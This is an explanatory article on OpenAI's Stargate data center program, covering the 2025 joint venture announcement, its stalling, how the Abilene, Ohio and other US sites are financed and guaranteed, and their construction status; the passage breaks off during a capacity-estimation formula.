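# Stargate: the OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle data center venture

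## What was announced, who owns it and what became of the company

Stargate is OpenAI's name for a program of very large data centers, most of them in the United States, that supply computing power for ChatGPT and the company's other AI products. President Donald Trump presented it at the White House on 21 January 2025 as a new company that would invest up to $500 billion. Four firms backed it: OpenAI; SoftBank, a Japanese investment group; Oracle, an American software maker that also rents out computing power; and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The founders registered the company in Delaware as Stargate LLC. A year later it reportedly had no employees and no building sites. Data centers with the Stargate name are nevertheless being built under separate contracts between OpenAI and its partners.

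### Compute and its units

To train an AI model, a developer runs many thousands of chips on a single calculation for weeks. The chips constantly exchange results, so they have to sit close together on a fast network. The finished model also needs chip time to produce each answer, which is called inference, and that demand grows with the number of users. The computing power used for training and inference is usually called compute. OpenAI's compute more than tripled in 2025 to roughly 1.9 gigawatts, equivalent to the electricity use of more than 1.4 million US homes, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*.

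A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of electrical power equal to one billion watts. Developers size data centers in gigawatts partly because the power supply often limits what they can build on a site. The figure can be IT power, which covers only the computers, or facility power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses and is always larger. If a site draws 1 GW and cooling and losses take 0.2 GW, the computers run on 0.8 GW. When a press release gives only "1 GW", the figure could be either kind.

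Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so a gigawatt powers more computation in 2026 than it did in 2023. Analysts therefore compare sites with different hardware by converting their chips into H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022. For example, 100,000 chips that each do 2.5 times the work of an H100 count as 250,000 H100-equivalents.

### The January 2025 announcement

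In 2024, before the company existed, OpenAI and its main supplier of computing power at the time, Microsoft, used the name "Stargate" for a planned $100 billion AI supercomputer. They took the name from the 1994 science-fiction film, in which stargates are portals to other worlds.

The 2025 version was five times as large and had different backers. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would "begin deploying $100 billion immediately". SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The first equity funders, who would invest in return for ownership, were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. Microsoft was named only as a technology partner, along with Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI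 itself and the chip designer Arm. The partners were still looking for further sites "as we finalize definitive agreements", so at least some of the binding contracts were not yet final.

Gerut (2025) reports in *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* that Trump, speaking at the White House, spoke of 100,000 new jobs and promised executive orders to secure the energy supply. Oracle's founder, Larry Ellison, said that about ten data centers of half a million square feet each were already under construction in Texas, so work on the first Stargate site had begun before the company was announced.

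OpenAI's announcement gives no ownership shares. The available figures come from The Information, a subscription technology news site, not from a filing. It reported two days after the announcement that OpenAI and SoftBank would commit $19 billion each and hold 40% each. Oracle and MGX would contribute $7 billion each, and the rest would come from loans and from limited partners, who supply money without managing the business. The four commitments total $52 billion, about half of what the partners had said they would deploy immediately. Within a day of the announcement, Elon Musk said they did not have the money.

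The Financial Times reported the same week that the data centers would serve OpenAI exclusively. That would have made OpenAI part-owner, operator and sole customer of the same buildings, while SoftBank would have had to raise money for assets that another firm ran. This division of roles may help explain why the two companies fell out over control of a site.

### What replaced Microsoft's first refusal

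OpenAI had once relied on Microsoft for all its computing power, and their old terms would have kept it from joining such a venture. On the day of the announcement, the two companies signed a new agreement that gave Microsoft a right of first refusal when OpenAI wanted more computing power. OpenAI could go to another provider only if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity.

Microsoft's right to be offered OpenAI's orders first lasted nine months. Sacra's *OpenAI diversifies cloud compute partners* recounts that the companies ended it when they renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft remains a very large supplier, with a $250 billion purchase commitment from OpenAI for its Azure cloud service. A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for future computing capacity, and it does not appear as debt on the buyer's balance sheet.

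### The company that did not get started

Oracle's executives were the first to say publicly that little of the new company was in place. In March 2025 Ellison told investors that Oracle had not signed any Stargate contract, though he expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* quotes Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, as saying in June that Stargate "is still in formation". This need not contradict the Delaware registration, because registering a company takes little more than a form and a fee, while a working joint venture needs capital and an agreement on who decides what. Asianet Newsable reported that Catz also called Oracle's business with OpenAI "part of our future very much so", which implied that Oracle could sell to OpenAI without the joint venture.

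By July the Wall Street Journal was reporting that Stargate had not completed a single data center deal and was cutting its near-term goals, as Gil summarizes in *OpenAI and Softbank’s $500 Billion Data Center Project Is Already Stumbling*. The target for 2025 had shrunk to one small data center in Ohio. One dispute was over where to build. OpenAI hesitated to use sites tied to SB Energy, the SoftBank company that builds power plants and data centers, according to Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim*.

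SoftBank acknowledged the delay but did not acknowledge the quarrel. On its August 2025 earnings call, it attributed the slow progress to site selection and coordinating the parties, according to Alpha Spread's *SoftBank Group Corp*. The companies continued to present the joint effort publicly as on course, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared by video at a SoftBank event in July 2025, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*.

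OpenAI had meanwhile tried to build data centers itself. Soon after the White House event, its employees were scouting for sites that could each take 0.8 to 1.2 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate firm that would construct the buildings and lease them back to OpenAI. Some wanted to use it only to raise money. Both ideas failed because lenders wanted a large premium from OpenAI and offered better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

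It is less clear how firmly the lenders refused. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* says they were unwilling to back billion-dollar projects from a loss-making company at all. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* attributes the reluctance to OpenAI's investors, who balked at the upfront cost. All three articles draw on the same reporting by The Information, so their agreement on the main point is not independent confirmation.

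OpenAI went back to its partners separately. It agreed with Oracle in July 2025 to develop 4.5 GW at several US sites, and the two reportedly share cost overruns and savings. The talks with SoftBank took longer and centered on a 1 GW site in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI had hoped to make it the first data center it built itself, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own it. OpenAI's negotiators flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025, and the two sides reached an agreement after a very long meeting at SoftBank's headquarters in Tokyo.

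Under the compromise announced on 9 January 2026, SB Energy builds and owns the Milam County campus and OpenAI leases it long-term. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy. OpenAI kept control of the design, which covers how the chips are grouped and linked, the racks, the cooling and the power equipment. This was a substantial concession by SoftBank, because the design determines which hardware the building can hold. The joint venture company has no part in the deal.

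*Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled*, published by The Information in February 2026, reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The article cited three people involved in the venture, which it called a "shelved idea". Anissa Gardizy, the reporter, wrote in a newsletter for The Information that people in the industry, and even inside OpenAI, joked that Stargate was less a master plan than a "vibe".

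The Decoder noted that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank all declined to comment. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had given a more favorable explanation at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying that the company deliberately works through partners to protect its balance sheet. The two explanations can both be true, since a company that cannot borrow cheaply has good reason to let others borrow. The claim about staff rests on anonymous sources, but it fits what Catz said on the record and the deals that followed, such as the lease of a 10 GW campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

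The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture in favor of large two-party deals. OpenAI replied that Stargate is an "umbrella for our compute strategy", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. According to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s USD 500bln "Stargate" plan to secure computing power is being reworked*, its executives said the guiding principle was still to build more compute, but neither reply defends the joint venture.

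### From company to label

By July 2025, OpenAI was already using the word in this looser way. It called the data centers it was building with Oracle "Stargate Sites", although the work was apparently taking place outside the joint venture, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. SoftBank was not financing any of the new Oracle capacity, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass. But SoftBank held the Stargate trademark, Wccftech reported, so OpenAI was using its partner's brand for projects in which SoftBank had no share. Altman also counted the Oracle contract toward the White House promise. "With this deal, we expect we will exceed the $500 billion commitment", he told employees in a memo printed in Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025).

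SoftBank accepted the wider meaning of Stargate in September. In a joint release on the 23rd, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle described it as "OpenAI's overarching AI infrastructure platform" (SoftBank, 2025). They announced five new sites, three under Oracle and two under SoftBank and OpenAI, and assigned none to a joint company. Their total of nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion also included the first site in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI's projects with CoreWeave, a cloud provider that had not been among the founders.

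This changes what the $500 billion refers to. In January it was the amount one new company would invest, but by September it was the total that several firms planned to spend on capacity for OpenAI, which could be reached without Stargate LLC spending anything. Even by this looser count, the partners were too optimistic in expecting to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI missed its goal of lining up 10 GW through SoftBank and Oracle by then and turned to Amazon, Google and others.

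In November 2026, OpenAI was looking to call its data centers "compute campuses" in the hope of winning people over, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*.

### Legal status and present leadership

It is hard to establish whether Stargate LLC still exists. The best public evidence is SoftBank's *ソフトバンクグループレポート 2026* (2026), the Japanese edition of its annual report, which lists SoftBank's main subsidiaries, affiliates and joint ventures at the end of March 2026. No Stargate company is on the list. Because the list covers only the main holdings, a dormant company could be missing from it, but a company into which SoftBank had paid anything close to $19 billion is very unlikely to be. The list includes Energy Global, the parent of the SB Energy business, with about $3 billion of paid-in capital, and even a genetic-testing venture with ¥15 billion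 (roughly $100 million). The report's chapter on risks describes the "Stargate Project" as something SoftBank announced jointly with OpenAI and others, and names Milam County as part of it. Most likely, the company survives on paper at most, and SoftBank never funded it on the reported scale.

OpenAI's share prospectus might settle the matter. The company disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed a confidential draft for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. The draft stays out of public view until OpenAI chooses to publish it, and the company had not decided on timing, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO*.

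OpenAI's managers direct its side of the program, and most of the senior ones changed in 2026. Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, left for Meta with two colleagues, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). Keith Heyde, who had argued for OpenAI to have its own data centers, also left. Sachin Katti, who had come from Intel in late 2025, took over Stargate in March, and the head of data centers, Chris Malone, had left by August. In October OpenAI put compute and infrastructure under Uday Ruddarraju, who ran infrastructure at Musk's xAI until July 2025. Katti stays on as an adviser. Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that he would now have to spend more time on the commercial side.

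## How the data centers are paid for

The founders of Stargate LLC reportedly committed $52 billion in equity, about a tenth of the $500 billion total, so the other $448 billion had to come from debt or other companies.

Altman denied Musk's claim that the partners did not have the money, and Rene Haas, who runs the SoftBank-controlled Arm, called the backing "quite solid". Musk, whose xAI competes with OpenAI, was right that the partners did not have the money in hand the week of the announcement, but they have since raised very large sums. SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI two months after the announcement, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. According to *OpenAI*, a research note from the data firm PitchBook (Rolfes, 2026), OpenAI had raised $181.2 billion of equity by July 2026. Investors put that money into OpenAI, not Stargate LLC. Developers finance the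 buildings separately, one site at a time.

### Abilene, from the banks to OpenAI

The first site, in Abilene, Texas, belongs to a joint venture of the data center builder Crusoe, the investment manager Blue Owl Capital, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026). Blue Owl's funds and Crusoe began with a $3.4 billion venture for a first phase of 206 megawatts. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan for it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), a release from Blue Owl's lawyers. Four months later, lenders led by JPMorgan provided another $7.1 billion for the second phase, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025).

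The two loans add up to $9.4 billion. TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025), which summarizes an interview with Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, puts financing for the whole campus at $15 billion. If that figure includes both loans, the banks supplied about 63% of the money, and the owners and their investors supplied the remaining $5.6 billion.

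The financing depended on a 15-year agreement with a single customer, Oracle, which is rated investment-grade, meaning that rating agencies consider it unlikely to default. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with chips and sells the computing to OpenAI.

Oracle's part costs the most. The Abilene buildings cost $15 billion for 1.2 GW, or about $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total, including chips, according to *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026). The buildings would then account for at most a quarter of the cost, and the chips for most of the rest.

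If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. It would still owe rent to the developers, and it would own chips that lose value each time Nvidia releases better ones. Oracle could sell the computing capacity to other customers, but at a low price if OpenAI had failed because demand for AI had fallen.

The developers would lose nothing as long as Oracle kept paying rent. If Oracle defaulted too, the owners' equity would absorb the next losses. That equity is about $1.1 billion in the first phase, assuming the $3.4 billion includes the loan. JPMorgan and the other lenders would lose money only if the buildings then brought in less than the outstanding debt. In effect, the banks are lending against Oracle's credit. The owners also face a longer-term risk, because after 15 years they will need a tenant who still wants a building designed for the chips of 2025.

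### Oracle's $300 billion contract

Oracle's July 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for up to 4.5 GW beyond the original Abilene campus, involves much larger sums. In the September release published by SoftBank, the partners valued it at more than $300 billion over five years, or about $60 billion a year. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which projects its current sales over a full year, was about $50 billion in late November. At that rate, OpenAI's entire revenue would fall about $10 billion short of the average annual payment to Oracle.

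The comparison overstates OpenAI's payments in the early years. Oracle cannot bill for unfinished sites, so the payments should start well below $60 billion and later rise above it. But Oracle is only one supplier, and OpenAI has also promised Microsoft $250 billion.

OpenAI therefore has to increase its revenue enough to cover its contracts or keep raising money. Rolfes cites company projections of about $27 billion of cash burn in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027, and a revenue target above $280 billion for 2030. Revenue would have to grow more than fivefold in four years, from $50 billion, to reach that target. It has risen quickly so far. Rolfes put annualized revenue at only about $25 billion in July 2026, although that figure and the $50 billion may not use the same accounting basis.

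The contract would pay Oracle about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, while Nvidia estimates that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and equip. The difference has to cover electricity, staff and interest. If Oracle's leases at the new sites run as long as the one in Abilene, it will owe rent for about ten years after the five-year period ends. To cover that rent, it would need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take its place.

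### Commitments that are not debt

OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities on 31 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*, which draws on The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements. Its capital spending for the quarter was $46 million, but it had signed about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute.

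Both can be true because, under US accounting rules, a company generally records a liability only when it has borrowed money or received something it has not yet paid for. Suppose OpenAI agrees in 2026 to buy $10 billion of computing a year from 2028 to 2032. Its 2026 balance sheet shows no liability for the deal, because the supplier has delivered nothing. From 2028 it books each month's computing as an expense, and only unpaid bills appear as liabilities, so the full $50 billion never appears at once.

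When a landlord hands over a building, the tenant records the value of the future rent as a liability. Until then, the tenant mentions the lease only in the notes to its accounts. For example, Nvidia (2026) lists $25 billion of data center leases that have not started in the notes to its quarterly report, while its balance sheet shows about $5 billion of long-term liabilities for leases that have.

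None of this is improper, but it makes the usual debt ratios nearly useless for judging OpenAI. A purchase commitment can be as hard to get out of as a loan, depending on its cancellation terms, which OpenAI has not published. Some of its past totals were evidently less firm than they sounded. In the fall of 2025 the usual figure for its infrastructure commitments was $1.4 trillion, Rolfes notes, but by February 2026 it was about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030.

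The $665 billion also predates the largest lease OpenAI has signed.

### The Ohio lease and Nvidia's guarantee

On 17 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rent about 8 GW of IT power at the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI signed 17 leases, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*, apparently one for each planned building. The leases run for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the end of construction in 2032. It will pay from revenue and investors' money, starting only when finished capacity becomes available.

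Payment on delivery protects OpenAI from delays, but SB Energy must spend for years without receiving rent. A developer has to buy land, transformers and turbines long before anyone installs a chip, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). At Abilene, Crusoe and its partners could borrow for this early spending because Oracle had signed the lease. In Ohio the tenant is OpenAI, and Nvidia concedes in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that leading AI labs often lack the credit history and investment-grade financing to secure such sites alone.

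Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and to guarantee part of OpenAI's obligations for the first 4.25 GW, up to $105 billion. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from each generation of chips installed in those 4.25 GW, and a 20-year lease is long enough for several generations.

The central promise is a residual value guarantee: Nvidia covers part of the loss if the site turns out to be worth less than an agreed sum. Data center, power and transmission costs make up that sum, called the guaranteed minimum value, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*. The guarantee applies if OpenAI misses its lease payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* quotes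 the options that Nvidia then has under its securities filing. It can:

- take over the lease itself
- require SB Energy to look for another tenant
- start a sale
- let the lease end
- postpone the choice for up to a year while paying certain project costs

Nvidia then generally pays the difference between the guaranteed minimum and whatever a new lease or sale brings in. If the minimum for one building were $12 billion and a new lease brought in $8 billion, Nvidia would owe $4 billion. OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for these payments, but if OpenAI is insolvent, Nvidia may recover little.

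The $105 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia's actual exposure may stay far below it. It covers all nine construction phases, and each guarantee generally takes effect only when the lease for that phase begins. Nvidia's exposure on each phase should then fall over the 20 years, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia could also afford losses on the guarantees better than almost any other company, because it made $118 billion in net income in the six months to July 2026.

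Nvidia's guarantee replaces much of the lenders' risk that OpenAI will fail with the risk that Nvidia will. Lenders still bear the risk that SB Energy fails to finish, because Nvidia owes nothing on a building that is not ready for service. The second half of the campus has no guarantor yet. According to SiliconANGLE's report on SB Energy's prospectus, Nvidia has an option to guarantee it, and OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines.

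Much of the money has also yet to be raised. In August, people with knowledge of the deal said that the partners had not yet settled the financing structure and that equity might come from SoftBank and a stock market listing of SB Energy (*Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). Nvidia's guarantee covers land, power and the building shell, but not chips. Based on Nvidia's revenue estimate, one generation of chips for all 8 GW would cost roughly $280 billion to $375 billion. In July, the companies had discussed about $350 billion of chip financing alongside a larger guarantee (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*).

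Local taxpayers may contribute too. Under a term sheet that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November, each building would be exempt from property tax for 15 years. In exchange, SB Energy would pay $120 million by September 2029, whether or not any building is running, and about $5.4 million a year for each working building. The payments would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all 17 buildings.

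### Why some headlines say 10 GW

The 10 GW figure for Pike County is the planned power supply. SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 GW of new generation, "which results in 8 IT-GW", according to Nvidia's announcement (2026). Deutscher's headline calls the site a "10-gigawatt" campus, and *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), from SB Energy's lawyers, describes a "10 GW data center" before giving OpenAI's share as 8 GW of IT power.

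The planned 10 GW of generating capacity is 1.25 watts for every watt that reaches a computer. Cooling and electrical losses account for some of the difference. A site may also need spare capacity for when a generator is out of service, so the facility itself may draw less than 10 GW. Natural gas accounts for 9.2 GW of the planned generation. Deutscher puts the cost of the power plant at $33 billion, with another $4.2 billion for transmission lines.

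### The charge of circular financing

Critics call this kind of deal circular. A supplier puts money into a customer, the customer buys the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the purchase as revenue. Sales can then look healthy even when outside demand is weak.

In September 2025, Nvidia offered to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI deployed up to 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Fortune (2025) reported that the companies still had not signed a final agreement in December, and Nvidia warned investors that it might never complete the investment.

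SB Energy also has circular ties, and Axios (2026) described the company as "awash in a sea of circular financing". OpenAI owns part of SB Energy, its landlord, having invested alongside SoftBank in January 2026. In return, SB Energy agreed to become "a major customer of OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2026). SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy its shares on set terms, for becoming the main tenant in Milam County. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion in January and $5.5 billion by the end of June, so SB Energy is in effect paying its tenant in stock. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* explains that SB Energy treats the warrants as a discount on the rent.

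Investors were also worried about the Ohio deal. According to Hong, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during trading in July after reports of a guarantee of up to $250 billion. By mid-August the figure was below $120 billion, and the companies settled on $105 billion.

Nvidia denies that the arrangement is circular: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is a fair description as long as OpenAI pays its rent to SB Energy, in which case the guarantee costs Nvidia nothing. OpenAI's revenue also comes largely from people and businesses who want its products, and is far larger than Nvidia's $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

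The guarantee still concentrates Nvidia's risk, which the denial does not address. If OpenAI fails because the market for AI has shrunk, Nvidia will sell fewer chips just as the guarantee falls due, and replacement tenants will be scarce. Nvidia argues that other customers could take over the site because so many already use its hardware. That would help if OpenAI lost out to a competitor, but much less in a general slump.

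Nvidia is also trying to attract more than $500 billion from third parties through financing platforms it launched with six financial institutions the week before the Ohio deal. Hong adds that US securities regulators made this easier in July, when they issued guidance concluding that some data center debt is not covered by a rule requiring sponsors to keep part of the risk. Outside lenders would make the financing less circular, but they would also take on some of the risk that Nvidia now carries.

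### Oracle's and SoftBank's finances in late 2026

Oracle spent the fall of 2026 raising money for its part of the program. In September, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise* that the company was spending on data centers faster than its business generated cash. Later that month, Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that worry about data center debt had returned, centered on Oracle.

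Oracle sold shares and bonds in November and said on the 20th that it was fully funded to carry out the OpenAI contract. It dismissed any reports to the contrary in advance as "incorrect and wrong", according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026) reports that the plan includes vendor financing, in which suppliers extend credit to their customer, but that Oracle said delivery did not depend on further talks with vendors. The statement covers Oracle's ability to pay for the equipment but not OpenAI's ability to pay Oracle. Because Oracle has borrowed to build, it is more exposed if OpenAI cannot pay.

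SoftBank has financed its commitments by borrowing and selling assets. In April 2025 it expected to borrow its first $10 billion for OpenAI from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders, and that November it sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion. Its share price now moves with OpenAI's prospects. Rolfes notes that it fell by as much as 13% in a day in June 2026 on reports that OpenAI might delay its stock market listing.

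SoftBank had hoped to bring in other shareholders through SB Energy, which filed to go public on 1 September 2026. SB Energy lost $3.21 billion on revenue of $138.7 million in the first half of the year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO* (2026). Most of that loss came from the rising value of its warrants rather than running costs, TechRepublic reported. A more basic problem is that SB Energy has $430 billion of data center contracts but no data center in operation, according to Latitude Media. It also told investors it was "substantially dependent on OpenAI".

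SB Energy may now wait until December or 2027 to go public, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Until then, SoftBank will have to put more of its own money into Ohio, find other investors or build more slowly.

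## The US sites, from Abilene to Ohio

Stargate's oldest site is in Abilene, in western Texas. Crews began clearing the land in May 2024, almost eight months before the White House announcement.

### Abilene

The campus has eight buildings, and its developer, Crusoe, says each holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or 400,000 in all. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, lists the complete campus at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, so each Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. The computers in each building can draw 103 MW. Cooling and electrical losses raise that to about 147 MW per building, which gives the 1.2 GW usually quoted for Abilene.

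Some of the electricity comes from a gas plant next to the second building, where satellite images from September 2025 show five turbines in place and five more under construction. The rest comes from the Texas grid, which carries power from local wind farms.

The cooling system is a closed loop. Liquid absorbs heat from the chips, releases it through chillers outside the building and flows back in. This uses more electricity than an evaporative cooling tower but loses very little water. According to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), filling the loop takes about two Olympic swimming pools of water per building. After that, the whole cooling system should need about as much water a year as four average households.

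Abilene's mayor, Weldon Hurt, gave a much higher figure, which OpenAI's *Stargate Community* repeats. He said the site will use half as much water in a year as the city uses in a day. Abilene has more than 120,000 residents, so that is over ten times what four households use in a year. The figures may differ because the mayor's covers the whole site and OpenAI's covers only cooling. Both amounts are small for a city of that size.

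It is less certain how much of the campus is running. The first building reached full operation around September 2025 and the second in December. On 10 September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Epoch AI counts all eight as running since 1 November, but it estimated the date for the last two from Building 3's progress. In March, Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 then took roughly seven more months. Oracle has given no date for either of the last two buildings, so 618 MW is confirmed and 824 MW is likely. At 824 MW, Abilene is the third-largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of by IT power and the second-largest by compute, after SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

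OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene. A week earlier, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there, about two buildings' worth, so the training run used at most around 100,000 of the site's chips. OpenAI also uses the site for inference.

### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI had planned to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the expansion, but Oracle disputed the report. The expansion did not go ahead for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the US sites, OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere. Work on the original eight buildings continued, and Oracle delivered four of them between April and September.

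By mid-April, Microsoft had partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent site, whose 900 MW capacity equals the difference between 1.2 GW and 2.1 GW. Crusoe had found a replacement tenant within weeks, as lenders to Stargate sites would hope. But demand for compute was very strong that spring, and Crusoe was offering land and plans rather than a finished building full of aging equipment.

### The other six sites

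The April survey covered six more sites. The table updates it with later satellite images and permits. It lists facility power first, with IT power in brackets.

| Site | Developer | Chip owner | Planned power | Power source | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas ("Frontier") | Vantage | Oracle | 2.0 GW (1.4 GW) | On-site gas engines | All ten buildings under construction, November 2026 |
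| Doña Ana County, New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | STACK Infrastructure, BorderPlex Digital Assets | Oracle | 2.2 GW (1.75 GW) | On-site fuel cells | Structural work on main buildings, no finished roofs, June 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW (0.86 GW) | Mostly new generation and storage built by SB Energy | First building framed and partly roofed, March 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin ("Lighthouse") | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW (0.9 GW) | Grid, with new solar, wind and batteries | Two buildings about half roofed, July 2026 |
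| Saline Township, Michigan ("The Barn") | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW (0.99 GW) | Grid, with new batteries | Groundwork for first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank, with Foxconn | SoftBank | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Some land cleared, April 2026 |

The seven surveyed sites, including Abilene, add up to a little over 9 GW of facility power. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 GW in the United States by 2029. At the time, about 0.3 GW was running in Abilene and nothing at the other six sites, so the 10 GW must consist mostly of contracts. OpenAI also uses the Stargate label for sites outside the survey, including a Microsoft campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. The PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which OpenAI leased in August, would be larger than all seven surveyed sites combined.

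Lordstown is mainly a factory where SoftBank and Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, make AI servers and data center equipment. Any data center there would be a small addition.

Schedules have slipped at several sites. In September 2025, Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave 2026 as the expected delivery date for both Shackelford and Doña Ana. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI now expects the first Shackelford building to start operating in August 2027 and the tenth in November 2028. Part of the gap exists because Vantage's late-2026 date is for handing the first building to its tenant, who must then install and test the chips. A state filing gives February 2027 as the end of construction on that building, and Epoch adds six months for installation.

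Epoch gives four other sites the same completion date, 31 December 2028, but the date is approximate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* bases it on a stormwater permit that runs to the end of 2027 and adds a year for caution. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* starts from December 2027, when the local utility is due to supply full power, and adds the one-year extension that the terms allow. For Milam County, Epoch used the typical building time at other sites, two to two and a half years from land clearing to 1 GW, and again allowed for delay. OpenAI originally said that Milam and Lordstown together could reach 1.5 GW by 2027.

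It is also unclear who will own the chips in Milam County. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists SoftBank as the owner, as the 2025 announcements implied. But OpenAI has since agreed to lease the campus and design its interior, and it may arrange for the chips as well.

Construction in Wisconsin is moving faster than the shared completion date suggests. Crews broke ground in January 2026 and had half finished two roofs by July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. In Michigan, OpenAI and Governor Gretchen Whitmer held a groundbreaking ceremony on 1 June, almost six months after crews started clearing the land. OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) describes the campus as 1 GW, which matches its IT power.

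### How Epoch estimates a site's capacity

Almost all the power that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much computing a building can hold. Epoch's analysts count the chillers or cooling towers on satellite images, along with the fans on each. They then estimate the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the remaining steps as two formulas:

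IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

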